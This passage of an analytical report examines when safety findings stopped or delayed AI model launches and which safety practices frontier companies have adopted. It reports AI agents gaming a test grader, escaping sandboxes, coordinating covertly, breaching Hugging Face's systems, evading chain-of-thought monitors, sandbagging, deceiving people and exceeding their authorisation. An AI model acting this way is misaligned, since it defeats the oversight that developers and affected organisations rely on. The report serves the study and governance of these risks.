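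Investors don't always resist caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay, but the chief executive had announced that delay himself. A committee that halted a launch against a chief executive's wishes would need the staff's support, which may be more likely than it was in 2023. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had fired, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board committee and the advisory group, that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The directors of 2023 explained almost nothing, but the employees who signed might well support a halt if the directors explained what the tests had found.

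## When have safety findings stopped or delayed a model?

Since 2024, about ten cases have become public in which a safety concern conflicted with a schedule at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI went ahead in the two earliest cases, both involving GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Most of the later cases ended in a delay, a restricted release or a pause in training. These outcomes are limited evidence of progress, because the companies announced most of the pauses themselves and a single security breach led to several of them.

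### Two launches of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike resigned. That July the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people who knew about the testing, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before the tests for catastrophic risks began, and that staff had squeezed those tests into a single week to meet it. OpenAI had also invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team admitted that the timing had been tight but thought a week was enough to finish the tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

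The complaint in that account was that testers had too little time to find out whether the model was dangerous. Nobody claimed that a manager had ignored a test showing danger. The Wall Street Journal went further in September 2024, reporting that an analysis finished after the launch put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. But OpenAI's August system card rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which the company's rules allowed. Outsiders can't resolve this conflict without seeing the analysis.

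The evidence is better for April 2025 because OpenAI published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That month the company updated GPT-4o after several changes to its training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

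Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. It decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

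Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' concerns. That seems right, but the testers' warning was vague. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers will usually launch a model that users like if the only warning is that it feels odd.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for problems like deception were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI promised that deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and user trials went well.

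### Caution before any accident

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. Samaa TV quotes his explanation that the company needed time for more safety tests, and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. OpenAI released the model that August. Altman didn't mention any safety finding, and OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer, so it is hard to say how much safety concerns contributed to the July delay.

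Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer this model to the general public because tests had shown that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a limited group of organisations that would use the model for defence. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause two months earlier, and the company said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction. Its leaders acted on the test results by choice, so they could decide differently next time. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Mythos still drew scrutiny from regulators and that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on the model in September.

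### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, as OpenAI was merging its safety teams into research, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was running it on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. To see what the model could do, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its products.

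The trouble began two months earlier:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent used an internal software store to leave a note for other agents. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but the store became their message board.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access. Around this time an internal team noticed both the message board activity and the internet access.
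- **4–5 July:** Agent activity crashed the store. The security team opened an incident, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the store, which wiped the board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents had a new board and were online again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for help with ExploitGym.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
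- **19–21 July:** An alert at OpenAI led investigators to the agents. The company connected them to Hugging Face the next day and went public the day after.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have been impossible. Most had already obtained the hidden code without doing the task, but they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the code. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. A few agents called the plan unethical in their written reasoning and dropped out.

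The breach therefore belongs in this record twice, because safety staff or their colleagues had a finding in late May that stopped nothing for more than six weeks. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone overruling the team that made the finding. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July apparently didn't know that the message board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Almost all of this relies on OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their study doesn't cover the missed warnings in May.

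OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors by studying this incident, and an attack is easier to catch after reading the logs. A stricter launch review wouldn't have helped, since OpenAI had no plan to launch this model.

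### The pauses of August and September 2026

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let work resume project by project. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

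When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it cited both the breach and evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The dates suggest that the breach mattered more, at least at first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause after the incident, and the company did not conclude until the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. If the pause began soon after 20 July, it was over or nearly over by then. Astra's test results probably better explain why OpenAI kept many Astra projects on hold afterwards. No government ordered any of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to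 delay the release.

Anthropic had discovered that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Yet on 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, in its post "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic revealed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. If those weeks ran up to the post, Anthropic had partly paused while saying it didn't need to.

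On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to answer a question using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found an unguarded route to a public chatbot and asked that for help. Under OpenAI's new August rules, staff had 30 minutes to clear the resulting alert or pause the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically, and that there was confusion about whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

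OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own defences again. It permanently abandoned the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, and once that turned out to be false, the company no longer had an argument for continuing. OpenAI halted most of the work on its best models in September after an agent asked a chatbot some questions, whereas nobody had stopped the tests in May when its agents reached the internet.

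### Astra and the model that didn't ship

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then used Astra to find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. OpenAI launched Astra two days after the rating but gave its most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to customers in its programme for defenders.

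This limit is a real concession to safety, and it also suits OpenAI's business. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales to firms defending themselves against cyberattack as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also launched the model despite another unwelcome finding. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor.

OpenAI had a safety argument for launching Astra. It had built a test, modelled on the July breach of Hugging Face, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra often seemed to know that it was in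 a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect restrictions, and that training may have worked better in situations resembling the July breach than in others.

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

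GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that staff findings can stop a launch at OpenAI. The company had promised in 2025 that deception could block a release, and here it apparently did. Jain's public role is also some evidence against the worry that the merger would silence people in her position. But neither she nor OpenAI has said who made the decision, though Altman would normally make it under the framework. OpenAI hasn't published the scores, so outsiders don't know how far the model fell short of the standard or whether GPT-6 Astra would have met it.

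Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that no private company should make this decision. A rival might use the delay to get ahead, and a company under more pressure might launch anyway. He expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The timing also counts against the stunt theory, since OpenAI made the announcement the day before its own developer conference.

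### What did the stopping?

| Case | What prompted concern | What the company did | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff complaints about rushed tests | Launched on schedule | Unnamed staff, through newspapers |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease | Launched, then reversed it within days | User complaints and OpenAI's review |
| Open model, July 2025 | Wish for more tests | Delayed it by weeks | Altman's post |
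| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber test results | Gave it to selected organisations only | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's internal model, May 2026 | A team saw agents get around restrictions | Carried on until the breach | OpenAI's report, after Hugging Face went public |
| OpenAI training, July–August 2026 | The breach, then Astra's cyber results | Paused for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | OpenAI |
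| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Probably breaches by its own models | Paused higher-risk environments for weeks | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber test results | Launched with limited cyber features | OpenAI |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Paused most work on its best models | OpenAI's report |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment test results | Shelved it | The Wall Street Journal and OpenAI |

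Incidents led to the widest pauses. Companies held back or restricted three models before release because of test results (Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra). When staff had only a complaint or a bad feeling, the launch went ahead. The sample is small, but the pattern fits how these companies work, since a tester with a score has a better chance of stopping or delaying a launch. The 2024 complaint about time matters for the same reason, because testers who get only a week will produce fewer scores that could stop a release.

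The effect of outside pressure is harder to assess. By August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office was promoting an AI Kill Switch Act. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That week, launching a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation. Most of this pressure followed the breach, so its effect can't be separated from the breach's. Anthropic restricted Mythos months earlier, so that decision is better evidence of what test results can do by themselves.

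### What the pauses cost

Only a few of the costs have been estimated. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small next to the billions that Anthropic spends on computing in half a year. Monitoring is a bigger and more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. A project with a fixed supply of chips can therefore do about 83% (100/120) of the work it did before. OpenAI is accepting that loss while racing its competitors, which is some of the strongest evidence that its safety effort has become more than symbolic.

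The cost of the delays is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and because it had never announced a date for Astra, outsiders cannot calculate how late the model was. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant missing an October launch. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, which released a new model on the same day. But OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and retrain it, so it has lost only the last stage of the work and any sales it misses in the meantime.

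### The cases nobody hears about

These ten cases are a skewed sample, probably skewed towards restraint. A company can look responsible by announcing that it held back a model, but it has no reason to disclose that it overruled its testers. The public learns of an overruling only if someone leaks it or the product fails publicly, as the sycophantic GPT-4o did. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies reveal half of their holds and outsiders learn of one overruling in ten. If the public knows of five holds and one overruling, the true numbers would be ten of each.

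Some of the bias in the public record runs the other way. When safety staff ask for another week of testing, or get a model retrained before anyone outside has heard of it, they leave no trace in that record. Companies may also keep quiet about a hold because announcing it would reveal the flaw that caused it. Anthropic did not mention for at least some time that it had paused training environments, and according to Jackson, OpenAI took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. The record also doesn't show how often testers raise false alarms, because nobody writes a review when managers launch over a tester's objection and nothing goes wrong.

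David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, so he was better placed than most to know what they left out. Mint reports that he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it can cite the pauses of 2026 as evidence. Robinson's criticism, as Mint reports it, concerns the company's pace and culture and doesn't identify a launch that went ahead against the evidence. If he knows of one, his confidentiality obligations as a former employee may prevent him from disclosing it.

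## Which company practices have in-house safety researchers changed?

Changes to a company's routines are a better sign of lasting influence than a decision to hold back one model, because routines also apply to later models. Safety researchers have pushed for four in particular: keeping models' written reasoning readable, reporting alignment tests in system cards, examining models' internals before release, and writing safety cases. Each is now in use at one or more frontier companies, but they constrain those companies to very different degrees.

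### Keeping the reasoning readable

Most current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of trouble. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the degree to which the text lets an observer detect what the model is about to do. It can be surprisingly high. For example, models that cheat on a task have often written something like "Let's hack" first.

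Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Transformers, the design behind nearly all frontier models, can do only limited computation for each piece of text they produce, so on a long problem they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models also tend to reason in writing on easier tasks where they don't need to, but further training could remove that habit.

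Developers usually train a reasoning model by rewarding good final answers, without grading its reasoning. If a grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training can push it towards the second if undetected cheating still earns points. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker tested this kind of training in 2025. After enough of it, their model still cheated but often no longer wrote that it meant to.

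In their 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni and 39 co-authors urged the whole industry to protect the reasoning. Of the 41 authors, 23 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Nobody from xAI signed. The two lead authors worked outside the companies at the time, Korbak at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, though both later joined OpenAI. The group asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. The group did not propose an absolute rule because they thought some kinds of training on the reasoning might make models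 behave better.

OpenAI adopted the main precaution, which is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its statement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. OpenAI also admitted that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of the training of released models. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. Redwood Research, an outside group, checked that analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In September 2026 OpenAI included the precaution in its proposed training guidelines, under which automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

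Even so, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor at most output lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it completed some sabotage tasks undetected.

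Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the most direct pressure on it, and the 2025 paper had listed several others. Very heavy reinforcement learning may make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding final answers that look good can also change the reasoning, since much of the same network writes both. Even a developer who uses a monitor only to find and close loopholes in training may, over many runs, end up favouring cheating that the monitor misses. Korbak was working on the cause of the drop in Astra-class models before OpenAI fired him that autumn.

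OpenAI replied that the evasion appeared largely when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions overall. The company had also found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning, which suggests that the problem may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These are fair points, but as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes, the company had also promised to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. It was therefore relying more on a method it had just found to be weaker. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a critical commentary, predicts that within a year the method will very probably be unable to do its present job.

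OpenAI has run the tests and published the results that the paper asked for. It is less clear that the results affect decisions, because Astra launched despite a large fall in monitorability. In their letter after the firings, Korbak and colleagues took a harder line than the paper, writing that no frontier company should go ahead with developments that reduce monitorability further. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to prevent this. In ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI agrees that preserving monitorability needs "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". That is agreement in principle, and it gives OpenAI a reason to wait if its rivals don't sign.

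At the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed shared industry limits on how capable models may become, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria centred on monitorability. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits, and Pachocki admits that the suggested measure of capability, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies.

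### What system cards now contain

The system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 mostly covered errors the model might make and ways people might misuse it, such as spreading disinformation, planning attacks or invading someone's privacy. The closest thing to an alignment finding came from an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided, and found the model ineffective at this. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA for it and claimed to have a vision impairment. When testers asked it to reason aloud, it had written that it should not reveal it was a robot. The card described the episode but did not estimate how often GPT-4 would deceive people.

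Three and a half years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long section on alignment with measured rates, some of which are in the table.

| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model refuses a risky command | Trying to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the task | Looking for a way past it | 64% | 19% |
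| A simulated message board carries improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks with risky options | Unintended harm, such as a data leak or unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | As above | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran the tests without its usual surrounding safeguards and deliberately made them hard, so the figures overstate how often customers would see these failures. It built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on them directly. OpenAI also reports in the card that Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra.

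A marketing department would probably not ask for a table showing that the model already on sale ignores barriers 64% of the time, though such figures also help sell the upgrade. Publishing them lets outsiders check a claim of progress in a way the 2023 card did not.

There are serious gaps, and the most troubling comes from the fall in monitorability. OpenAI simulated Astra doing more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious misalignment flags as for Sol. It based those flags on the model's chain of thought, which is less revealing than before, according to the same card. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and its reasoning reveals this in 80, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and its reasoning reveals this in only 40. The flags would halve, but the misbehaviour would fall by just a fifth. Tests that check what a model did, like those in the table, are less exposed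 to this problem, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. The British institute's simulations of Astra also gave less reassuring results than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also kept revising the card. Six days after launch it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and it removed a chart from the section on "metagaming", where a model reasons about how graders will score it. On 22 September it corrected figures from a misconfigured health test. Anyone who relied on the card on launch day read a less careful version. OpenAI also changes its data and graders between cards, which makes trends hard to follow, and it warns readers not to compare most scores with older ones.

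According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic staff argued in a November paper that tests based on refusal rates and single questions may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The article also reports that most testing still takes place inside the companies. System cards accompany releases, so there was none for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

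### Looking inside a model before release

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception. They want to avoid relying on what the model writes or does in a test. Company researchers have done much of this work, notably Chris Olah's group at Anthropic.

Anthropic rehearsed an audit of this kind in early 2025. Researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a model to have a hidden aim of exploiting quirks in the systems that score models in training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, tests of behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access to the model, failed.

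A real pre-release audit followed in September 2025, before Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have been for show. The auditors took these steps:

1. They compared the model's internal patterns early and late in training and found that some of those which had grown stronger were linked to fake or suspicious situations.
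2. They ran tests of misbehaviour again while suppressing patterns of this kind.
3. They compared the amount of misbehaviour with and without the suppression.

The model misbehaved more in some tests when the auditors suppressed its apparent awareness of being tested. Anthropic still judged it better behaved than its predecessors and released it. Suppressing part of a network can have other effects, so the increase is only a rough estimate of how much this apparent awareness had improved the model's scores. The auditors could not have made that estimate by reading the model's answers.

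Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that making interpretability a reliable, practical tool for overseeing AI agents would take further research breakthroughs. No publicly known hold on a model since 2024 came from an interpretability result, so the practice has not yet faced much pressure. That may soon change, because OpenAI concluded from Astra's falling monitorability that the field needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought, though it did not name interpretability.

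### Safety cases

Google DeepMind already requires safety cases before some releases, though the practice is older than frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to safety-critical industries. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain what each result proves, so a reader can see which assumption, if false, would defeat the whole argument.

A simple case for a model that its developer monitors might run like this:

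1. The model cannot do serious damage without reasoning in writing.
2. People or monitors can understand what it writes.
3. The monitors catch harmful plans, and someone stops them in time.
4. So the model is unlikely to do serious damage.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that safety cases of this kind are not yet robust. Developers would first need to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and then keep its written reasoning legible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a simple check on the second step, in which any capable language model scores how legible another model's reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. The third step, catching harmful attempts reliably, is demanding. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful attempts and a model makes 20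 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The same year, researchers at Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe or sabotage its own tests, one of which relied on interpretability. Anthropic's policy later included a commitment, quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, to make an "affirmative case" about the risks from models with misaligned goals. The commitment would apply only once a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

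OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. The recommended measures include cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating, keeping tamper-proof records, and having strong models attack the company's sandboxes to find gaps.

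The review procedure would give safety staff more power than OpenAI's release rules do. Its steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, are as follows:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. A colleague writes a report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research. Any one of them can veto the run.
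5. If a new problem undermines the case, the company carries out a plan to pause every affected run.

The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but also a reason to make the safety case persuasive, which is presumably why the colleague's objections matter.

A safety case stopped work at OpenAI during the pause that followed the chatbot incident of 20 September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety cases programme, was among the researchers fired that autumn. The programme seems to have continued without her, whereas the Superalignment team lost its influence when it lost Sutskever.

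The rules are still provisional and limited. OpenAI described them as initial guidelines that it was putting into effect and expected to change, and The Indian Express notes that they covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The November post says the company's decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group. The methods are also immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to build risk results into a safety case, and companies apply different standards of acceptable risk, so two cases could both conclude "safe" and mean different things. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the proposal might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI genuinely carried out all of it.

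### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Regulation explains some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, matches the company's practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legal duties to report on risk make it harder for a company to stop publishing, even when results are embarrassing. But the GPT-4 card came out more than two years before either text took effect. The framework deals mainly with models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal ones only in some cases where a model might evade oversight. Regulation is a poor explanation for safety cases in training or for graders that can't see the reasoning.

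Customer demand probably explains more of what system cards contain. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI calls it the company's most aligned model and tells buyers they can delegate work to it with greater confidence. Anyone giving an agent access to a company bank account will want to know how often it makes unauthorised purchases, so OpenAI would have needed some of these tests even without an alignment team. Buyers have less reason to ask for interpretability audits, and no law or accident forced Anthropic to do one, so those audits are the clearest case of researchers introducing a practice because they wanted it. They are also the practice with the least visible effect on what companies release, which is a reason for caution about how much influence the researchers have.

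The strongest rival explanation for the changes of 2026 is that companies were responding to incidents. That July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that pre-release tests had missed and that appeared when staff began using a long-running model. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring some access. After the Hugging Face breach, it built two of the new tests for Astra, one with decoy targets and one with a message board. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also links OpenAI's wider monitoring to the breach. Safety cases had been available since 2024, but OpenAI made them part of training only after the breach.

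OpenAI could still have responded to the breach by repairing its sandbox and carrying on, as it did in early July. Instead, it eventually adopted written arguments, formal objections and a veto for the head of safety, and it already employed people who had been working on safety cases. Most likely, the breach persuaded executives to act, and the researchers had a plan ready that might otherwise have waited years. Without the researchers, the response would probably have been mostly about computer security.

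Competition has helped to spread practices that are easy to copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers are exploring documentation modelled on safety cases. But competition also works against readable reasoning. Some researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and if those models turn out to be more capable, a company that keeps to text will fall behind. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep more careful companies from being put at a disadvantage, InfoCom reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. A rule on monitorability would be a good early test of that body, since each company might have to give up a better model to comply.

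## Does company employment change what gets studied and published?

Interpretability audits and safety cases were research topics before any company used them, so an employer that influences what its staff study also influences which practices the industry can adopt later. Several studies that tried to measure this influence by sorting papers found that company researchers publish on somewhat different subjects from university researchers, but the studies do much less to explain why. A company may steer its staff towards certain questions, or it may hire people who already wanted to work on them.

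### What the companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Each institution was credited with a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

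They sorted the papers in stages:

1. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "risk", "bias" or "alignment", which removed about half.
2. A language model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability. It kept 1,178, of which 383 came from the companies.
3. A language model put each of those into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias.
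4. A separate keyword search went back to all the generative AI papers and looked for eight high-risk topics that matter once a product is in use.

Company researchers devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for university researchers. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. University researchers had come to do almost all the work on ethics and bias. The high-risk topics accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These percentages are calculated from the paper counts in the table.

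| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictiveness | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
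| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

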